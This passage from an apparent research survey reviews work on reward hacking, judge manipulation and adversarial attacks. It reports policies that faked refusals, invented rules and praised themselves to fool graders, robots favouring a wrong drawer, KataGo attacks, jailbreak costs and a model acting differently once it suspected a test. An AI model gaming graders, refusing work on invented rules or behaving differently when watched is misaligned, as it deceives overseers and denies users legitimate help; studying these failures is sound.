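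A natural response is to let the judge reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a design like Gao and colleagues'. A large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, to agree with the gold judge, and then trained policies against them.

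Policies trained against judges that did not reason behaved as in 2022. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges did very well with the gold judge too, provided that the smaller judge had learned by copying the gold judge's written reasoning. How closely a judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand was a poor guide to the result:

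| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with written marking criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning not copied from the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
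| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The high scores did not reflect good answers. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, one of these policies refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning 350-word essays. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

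Policies in preliminary runs had also produced answers designed to manipulate the judge, so the team had added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judge's instructions. Training nevertheless produced answers that got past these protections. The team then rewrote the instructions again to target the fake refusals, but the gold judge still failed to detect them.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The policy, which was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That was slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, both far stronger models than Llama 3.1 8B. Policies trained from two other models scored lower, so the exploit may depend on the starting model.

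In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this policy would have looked like a complete success, because the proxy and gold scores rose together. The gold judge can expose only the proxy errors it doesn't share, and a proxy that copies the judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers.

### The wrong drawer

Robotics offers a cleaner test because a simulator can record what actually happened. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In some runs, the reward came from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In others it came from the simulator's own record of the task. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. Training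 changed these rates as follows:

| Source of the reward | Success (percentage points) | Wrong drawer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Developers who relied on the usual checks would have noticed nothing wrong. The success rate went up, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognize. When the failure was an open upper drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

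Luo and colleagues explain the result with the e^(βr) reweighting that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. The reweighting therefore makes both more common and the other, low-scoring failures less common. If every attempt received its group's average score, optimization with β = 2 would raise successes from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 23 per cent. The measured rates after training were about 27 and 25 per cent.

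A bad outcome can therefore spread even if it scores no higher than a good one, as long as it scores higher than the outcome it replaces. Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the red cube rather than low-scoring failures. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement. In the other two, they fell to zero and the robot succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

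The drawer result carried over to a real robot arm. The arm tried the wrong drawer in 8 per cent of trials before training, 24 per cent after training on Robometer's scores in simulation, and 10 per cent after training on the simulator's record. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so they are fairly rough.

Under stronger optimization, the result depends on which outcome has the very highest scores. In some runs with a simpler form of training, the policy concentrated on the few behaviours that Robometer rated best. Wrong-drawer attempts came to dominate and success fell, much like the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. Luo and colleagues regard the two patterns as weaker and stronger forms of the same process.

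### How training reaches rare flaws

Many of the exploits in these experiments already occurred in the starting policy, and training made them common. Before training, the robot opened the wrong drawer in about one of every seven attempts, and the models wrote some long or flattering answers. It is reasonable to call this drift. Training favours these flaws, as it favours success, because the reward model scores them highly. A developer can anticipate them by using the reward model to score the starting policy's failures.

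The policy that wrote the Reddit summaries had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the starting model, so a typical summary was about 10^108 times as likely under the new policy as under the starting model. No feasible amount of sampling from the starting model would have produced one. Reinforcement learning could reach them because each update starts from the policy produced by the last. An odd phrase that raises the score slightly becomes common, and the next odd phrase builds on it.

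The fake refusals may have developed in a similar way. The gold judge's scores for these policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. Liu, Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy after enough exploration, but steady growth in a strategy that was rare at the start could produce the same pattern. If an exploit begins as one answer in a million and each step raises its odds by 2 per cent, it accounts for only about one answer in a thousand after 350 steps, which is easy to miss. It accounts for half of the answers after 700 steps and nearly all of them after 1,000.

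Training can therefore reach rare and extreme flaws, but it does so through steps that each raise the score. The robot trained on the simulator's record had the same optimizer and the same opportunities to open the wrong drawer, yet it opened that drawer hardly more often than before. When exploiting a flaw does raise the score, though, training can exploit it as persistently as an attacker would. Liu, Yu and colleagues added safeguards to the judge's instructions, but policies trained against the new instructions still learned to manipulate the judge. Defenders of the worst-case standard expect this when designers patch a measure and keep optimizing it.

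These results are consistent with Pope's claim that gradient descent is not looking for a way around the designers' methods, but that claim is little reassurance when a reward model has a known loophole. If a proposal relies on a reward model, an objector has good reason to ask whether some bad outcome scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. That is easier to check than whether any loophole exists, at least for failures that the starting policy already produces. Failures that appear only after hundreds of updates are harder to check for, because the starting policy produces no examples to score.

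It is less clear whether more capable policies exploit their graders more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Four years later, a policy with 8 billion parameters fooled a judge with about 120 billion, so a larger grader is not much protection.

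## How far countermeasures limit the exploitation of reward models

In most of these experiments, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. If people instead keep rating the policy's latest outputs, the reward model can learn about each exploit soon after the policy starts using it. Some critics of the worst-case standard conclude that a grader needs to be accurate only about the kind of outputs the current policy produces, and that a loophole elsewhere does no harm if people correct it before training leads the policy to it.

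### Whether fresh feedback is enough

Ryan Greenblatt defended this view in 2023, in the comments on an essay by the research group FAR AI about how easily one AI system can exploit another that helps to train it. Suppose a policy starts producing bad answers that the reward model overrates. Raters mark these answers down, and developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings. It will still have other flaws, but each round lets developers safely optimize the policy a little further. On this account, weak robustness only means that developers need more ratings, and Greenblatt thought larger models were learning from fewer ratings. His argument requires that the policy not fool the raters.

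Adam Gleave of FAR AI partly agreed, but warned that the number of ratings might grow exponentially. The number depends on how much the reward model learns from each correction. Suppose 20 quirks, such as a needless apology or an extra heading, each raise the score undeservedly. If one correction teaches the model to ignore a quirk wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction covers only one exact combination of quirks, there are about a million combinations to correct. In that case, Gleave thought, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

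He expected the trouble to start when developers want a model to do much better than the human examples it learned from. That would take far more reinforcement learning, and people might not rate new outputs fast enough to catch an exploit before the policy learned it. Greenblatt agreed that such long training against a fixed reward model was probably hopeless without a very strong KL penalty, but he thought developers could easily avoid this by continuing to collect ratings.

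Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model does. Greenblatt expected it to make the product somewhat less useful. He argued that the failure should appear early, because it doesn't require a clever model, and that companies would have commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or might only train it to fool the developers better.

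Gleave suggested a precaution in which developers would train the policy for a while, collect ratings of its new outputs and retrain the reward model. They would then return the policy to its last saved version and repeat the training, so that the version they kept had never been rewarded for the exploit. This would take more ratings than the usual method, and the number of extra ratings would be a rough measure of the burden of weak robustness.

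The 2017 experiments that introduced the method support both Greenblatt's claim and his condition. When the researchers collected all the ratings at the start instead of throughout training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. But the robot hand that blocked the camera had fooled the raters, so more ratings from the same camera angle would only have rewarded it further.

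### Staying close to the starting model

Both men counted on this penalty to slow exploitation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from training on a flawed reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the idealized account of training, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly rated answer by an extra factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is 1, 150 when it is 0.2, and 22,000 when it is 0.1.

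Their formulas also let developers estimate the damage before training. They sample answers from the starting model, score them with both the reward model and a better judge, and calculate how the better judge's average score would change at each penalty strength. The estimate will miss any flaw too rare to appear in the sample.

A strong penalty restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured this effect using Gao and colleagues' design, but with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which left the policy significantly worse than it could have been. With five reward models combined, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in performance.

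### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble. The models learned from the same data, but from different random starting points and with the examples in a different order. The team tried scoring answers by the models' average score, their lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score applies a small worst-case standard to every answer, since a low score from any one model gives the answer a low score overall.

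In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization. Simple averaging still overoptimized when some labels were wrong. The ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding the small KL penalty prevented it.

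Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and found a clearer limit. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test answers. But two reward models built on different language models gave their top scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made them disagree even more. Reward models built on the same language model tended to score the same answers too highly.

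Ensembles of reward models built on five different language models worked better than those built on one, but they still failed when every member made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Policies trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats.

Suppose each member's error has a part that all members share and an individual part. Averaging n members divides the variance of the individual part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans with normal errors, the winning plan was worth 2.3. Averaging five graders with fully independent errors would pick a plan worth about 3.0. If the graders shared half of their error variance, five would reach only 2.56, and an unlimited number 2.65. Taking the lowest score instead of averaging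 doesn't help when every member overrates the same answer.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as an ensemble grows, its results approach those of the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but not if the members share a bias. The training data is an obvious source of shared bias, since a preference for long answers among the raters will affect every member. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar results from a single network with three separate scoring layers. This design needs less computation than an ensemble of separate networks, but layers that depend on the same network seem unlikely to make very different mistakes.

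### Finding the flaws first

Developers can also look for a reward model's flaws before training a policy on it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scored high and a second one scored very low. They attacked three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the target had given the worse answer the higher score in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases for the three models. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

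For comparison, the team trained ordinary policies on the same reward models for three times as long as was useful. These policies produced successful attacks in only 18 to 24 per cent of cases. Ordinary training mostly missed serious flaws that were present, which supports the critics' distinction between an adversary and an ordinary search for high scores. But those runs lasted only 240 steps, whereas the fake refusals described earlier took 700 or more to spread.

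Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as examples of worse answers, and retrained a reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. The reward model's score on a standard accuracy test rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, so developers who relied on that test would have seen almost no difference.

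The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The method also shares the main weakness of ensembles. It relies on the second reward model to detect bad answers, so it misses any that both models overrate.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained on them drifted less from the starting model, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. High-strength adversarial training did not significantly improve on medium-strength training.

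The answer to Gleave's question about how much each correction teaches depends partly on whether corrections carry over to other tasks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. Developers can then lower the reward for any answer the auditor flags. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others, which suggests developers need not correct every exploit separately.

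A policy that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although training had not directly rewarded sycophancy. Sycophancy is very different from working against developers, but the result gives some support to Gleave's worry that rewarding an exploit can change a model's behavior beyond the task where it was rewarded.

### Reward models that follow the policy

Another approach is to keep updating the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

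One countermeasure, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. These can help reveal exploits because they tend to differ between normal and exploiting answers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.75 among normal answers and 0.67 among exploiting ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. After each training step, R2M retrains a small part of the reward model to use this information.

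Huang and colleagues compared R2M with simpler options. The win rates below show how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to reference answers:

| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B (%) | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.6 | 42.3 |
| Fixed | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Given extra training beforehand, then fixed | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Scoring layer retrained at every step | 31.8 | 66.9 |
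| R2M | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Retraining only the scoring layer helped a little with dialogue but did worse than a fixed reward model on summaries. One likely reason is that it used no new human ratings. Instead, the software labeled the highest-scoring answer in each group as better and the lowest-scoring as worse. If the highest-scoring answer was a needless apology, retraining would have reinforced the reward model's mistake.

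R2M chooses its examples the same way but rescores them using the hidden states. It did learn something about human preferences, since its accuracy on a separate set of preference data was 77 to 79 per cent, up from 72 per cent for the original reward model. But it cannot replace the human correction that Greenblatt had in mind, because the reward model can't learn from hidden states which answers people would approve of after seeing them.

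R2M also let policies move further from the starting model than usual, while adversarially trained reward models kept them closer. Both approaches improved the judged results, so distance alone is a poor measure of exploitation.

### Training without a separate reward model

Greenblatt pointed out that developers might not need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. It treats λ ln(P(x)/Q(x)) as the score of answer x, where P and Q again stand for the trained policy and the starting model. Training adjusts the policy to fit these scores to people's choices, using the same formula developers use to fit a reward model.

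Gleave suspected that dropping the reward model only hid the problem inside the policy, and suggested testing this the way Gao and colleagues had tested reward models. Rafailov and colleagues did so in 2024 and found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, often before training has gone through the data once. Even without a reward model, the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a policy can fit them well while becoming more likely to give bad answers that nobody has rated.

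### How the cost depends on the task

For summaries and everyday conversation, exploitation seems to be a recurring but manageable problem. Raters can usually recognize gibberish or a pointless apology, and developers can delay the damage by paying for several reward models, three times the computing or a steady supply of ratings. No remedy has removed the problem permanently, because each new round of training can lead the policy to produce kinds of outputs that the reward model was not trained on.

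Limiting the exploitation of reward models becomes more like an arms race when someone deliberately searches for flaws. The reward models that survived two rounds of attack had withstood only one method, and a different one might still succeed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also describes adversarial training as unstable, because the policy has to learn from a reward model that keeps changing.

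Countermeasures help least on tasks where the raters can't tell good answers from bad, such as writing long programs that people check with only a few tests. New ratings then contain the same mistakes as the old ones, and every reward model in an ensemble learns them. A critic who says that a reward model need only be good enough near the current policy has a strong case for a chatbot's tone, but not for work that its users can't check.

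Greenblatt and Gleave's disagreement about cost remains unresolved because these experiments did not measure how many human corrections a reward model needs as policies become more capable. Two rounds of about 1,000 attacks are a hopeful sign, but they came from an 8-billion-parameter attacker whose answers had flaws that people could easily see.

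## Experiments that attack trained systems directly

A more direct way to look for flaws is to train a second AI whose only aim is to make the first one fail. A successful attack proves that a loophole exists and indicates how much effort it takes to find. But because the researchers gave the second AI this aim, the attack isn't evidence that an AI with a different aim would look for loopholes.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

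Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it plays far better than any person and learned by playing against itself, so it had always faced an opponent playing to win.

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could submit positions to a copy of KataGo's neural network and see the output, but could not inspect the network's internals. It began with random play and practised against early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones. Each version of KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned.

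The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hand-written rule stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the patched version, and it learned to exploit a more serious flaw by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

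This attacker won 97.3 per cent of its games against the original KataGo. KataGo was examining about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Examining more positions helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72 per cent of games at 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

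The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs can beat it. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws since KataGo's release in 2019, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program. Defenders of the worst-case standard can cite this as proof that a system may perform excellently for years despite having a serious flaw. Pope could reply that the flaws did no harm until somebody built an adversary to find them.

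### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker's success rate gradually fell, and it won none of 50 games against one later version. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against that same version, even though KataGo was looking much further ahead.

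Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after training KataGo for longer, and tried two others. They thought Go should be a favourable case because an attacker has few legal moves, making a program harder to beat sacrifices nothing else, and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring trap. Their standard, milder than a worst-case one, was that a program should avoid blunders people can easily avoid and take a lot of resources to exploit.

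In one of the new defences, they trained an attacker to beat the program, trained the program to beat that attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, compares the process to an arms race in cybersecurity. For the other defence, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was responsible for the flaw. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

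| Defence | New attacker | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions until December 2023 | Uses a trick without a ring | 512 | 91 |
| Practice from ring positions until May 2024 | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained as the next in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81 |
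| Different type of network | Retrained from the original attacker | 65,536 | 78 |

KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier attackers but not the next one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a person would find no harder to stop than the original. The program had learned to stop particular rings but not rings in general, much as elspood's clients kept writing filters for the latest attack on their web pages.

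The defences did make attacks require more computing. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games in the table won only 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require a way to find attacks with less computing.

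### A filter that must almost never fail

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which every missed danger, unlike a lost game of Go, could stand in for a catastrophe. A language model added a sentence to a story, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. Christiano had proposed the project.

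The researchers hired contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. They added these examples and automatic paraphrases of them to the classifier's training data, then gave the contractors software that helped them find more. This adversarial training at least doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the software and from 20 to 44 without it.

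Ordinary testing would not have revealed this improvement. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed only two or three of them. At that rate, it would still miss about 20,000 injuries in a billion examples. The classifier missed so few because it was strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences as well. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, but a filter this strict might do more damage on a task with fewer acceptable answers.

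The failures contractors found also became milder. One example that fooled the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst example in a sample from the final version only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more serious failures, including direct injuries. The doubled search time therefore partly reflects the contractors' skill, and a better attacker might have needed much less time.

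### Larger models and larger attacks

Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier, with 304 million parameters, and thought many of its mistakes came from its limited ability. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making models larger solves the problem. They attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam.

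Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest model succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

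Adversarial training was much more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models learned from fewer examples, though each example took more computing. They also resisted slightly modified attacks better, but no model reliably resisted attacks that had changed a lot.

Howe and colleagues then compared the compute needed for attack and defence. Let D be the compute a defender uses for adversarial training, and A the compute an attacker then needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time. For each model size, A grew roughly as D^s, with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the compute the attacker needed. The attacker therefore gained if both sides increased their compute by the same factor. But this advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued,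 a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend.

### Robustness in 2026

Attackers also adapt, so many published defences are weaker than standard tests suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Against two of them, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises similar work in which adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences in one study and all eight in another.

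The UK AI Security Institute found a way to jailbreak every model it tested, but some companies have made their models much harder to jailbreak. Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. He attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, because differences in general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that safeguards still vary between models and types of harmful request.

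In July 2026, FAR AI estimated the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with testers finding no universal jailbreak for an estimated cost below $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. A worst-case standard would also count a $14,000 jailbreak as a failure, but the higher price would still deter many attackers.

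In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A good score is useful information, but it doesn't show how well a model would withstand an attack designed for it.

### Attackers nobody has met

A system can be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has any reason to use. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this problem with research on defending image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. More than fifty papers assumed an attacker who starts with a random image and can make only tiny changes to it. Many of them claimed to be about security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers faced that restriction.

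One common example was a criminal who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over would be easier and more reliable, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Planning for the wrong attacker can also make a system less secure. Many proposed defences caused more mistakes on ordinary images, so an attacker could submit ordinary images until one fooled the system.

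Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, thought it usually too optimistic to assume no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 26 points on attacks. It improves overall accuracy if attacks make up more than 2/28 of inputs, or about 7 per cent. This way of choosing a defence works if all mistakes are about equally bad, but it gives little guidance when a single mistake could be irreversible.

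The complaint has less force against the Go experiments, because their attackers only played legal moves. Gilmer and colleagues agree with defenders of the worst-case standard that the problem extends beyond machine learning. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, and note that attackers can fool hand-written rules and human judges too. They advise specifying what an attacker wants, knows and can do before designing a defence.

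### When the main model can exploit its helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the essay that Greenblatt and Gleave discussed, asks similar questions about an AI and the systems that oversee it. The FAR AI essay (2023) argues as follows:

1. Most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check the main model.
2. Present machine learning systems are exploitable, and future helpers probably will be too.
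3. If the main model exploits a helper, training may reward the wrong behaviour or a check may miss it.
4. Proposals that depend on such helpers may therefore fail.

A reward model is one such helper. The essay rates several proposals by how able the main model would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have. The ratings are subjective:

| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
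|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

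A model has a strong incentive to fool the helper when training rewards the helper's score. A model that imitates examples gains nothing by fooling a helper, but imitation is mostly limited to human-level performance. In amplification, the model has good information about its own weaknesses but also an incentive to avoid questions that would trigger them. An auditing tool usually gives no reward, but developers who adjust the training after each failed audit give the model another chance to get past it. This is a milder version of the problem MacDermott raises with training against a test.

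The essay gives a 20 per cent chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that they will solve it afterwards, and 35 per cent that they never will. Here "solve" means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Cryptography offers some hope, because codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has so far survived intense scrutiny. The essay also recommends work on alignment methods that tolerate some exploitable helpers.

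The Go results are good evidence for the second step, since even a very capable system had a flaw that a much weaker one could exploit. They are weaker evidence for the third step, because the Go attacker played too badly to win without exploiting a flaw, whereas a policy trained on a reward model can also raise its score by doing the task better. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training found serious flaws much less often than a dedicated attacker did.

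The harm also depends on what a loophole rewards. The essay imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for endlessly circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker with stickers could waste the passengers' time, but the car would still be penalized for crashing. To reject a proposal because its reward model has loopholes, an objector needs a plausible loophole that rewards something as bad as a crash.

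## Experiments on what reinforcement learning teaches models to seek

The Go attackers looked for flaws because their developers trained them to. Critics of the worst-case standard such as Turner and Pope doubt that ordinary training would teach models to do this. Their argument looks weaker if reinforcement learning tends to teach models to aim for a high grade.

A model that seeks to please its grader and a model that seeks to do what people intend are hard to tell apart, because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the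 grader rewards.

### Implanting opposite beliefs

The obvious method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, noticed that a conflict between grader and user was staged, and sided with the user because it thought doing so would pass the test.

Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented blog posts, internal memos and news articles. Some described an OpenAI code grader that gives higher marks to programs written in a certain style, such as using single quotation marks instead of double. The documents never described an AI acting on this information, so a model could not imitate behavior it had read about.

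The method failed in early trials, when the documents gave only one authority's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. The final method gives two authorities conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants single quotation marks and the leadership wants double, and another copy learns the reverse.

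Let R₁ be how often a copy uses single quotation marks when it believes the grader wants them, and R₂ how often the other copy uses them when it believes the leadership does. The measure is

ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

The measure is zero if the model favours neither authority and positive if it favours the grader. With rates of 80 and 20 per cent, it is about 2.8. The logarithms matter because a style that a model already uses 98 per cent of the time has little room to become more common.

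To test the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, and checked whether the measure could identify which was which. It usually could, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The open model it came from, gpt-oss-120b, already favoured the grader, and the training had shifted it towards the users. The measure is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single model favours.

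### The shift during o3's training

The main experiment made such a comparison using four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

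Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more on average, whichever authority opposed it. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more likely to follow whatever they read. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some of the longer exercises.

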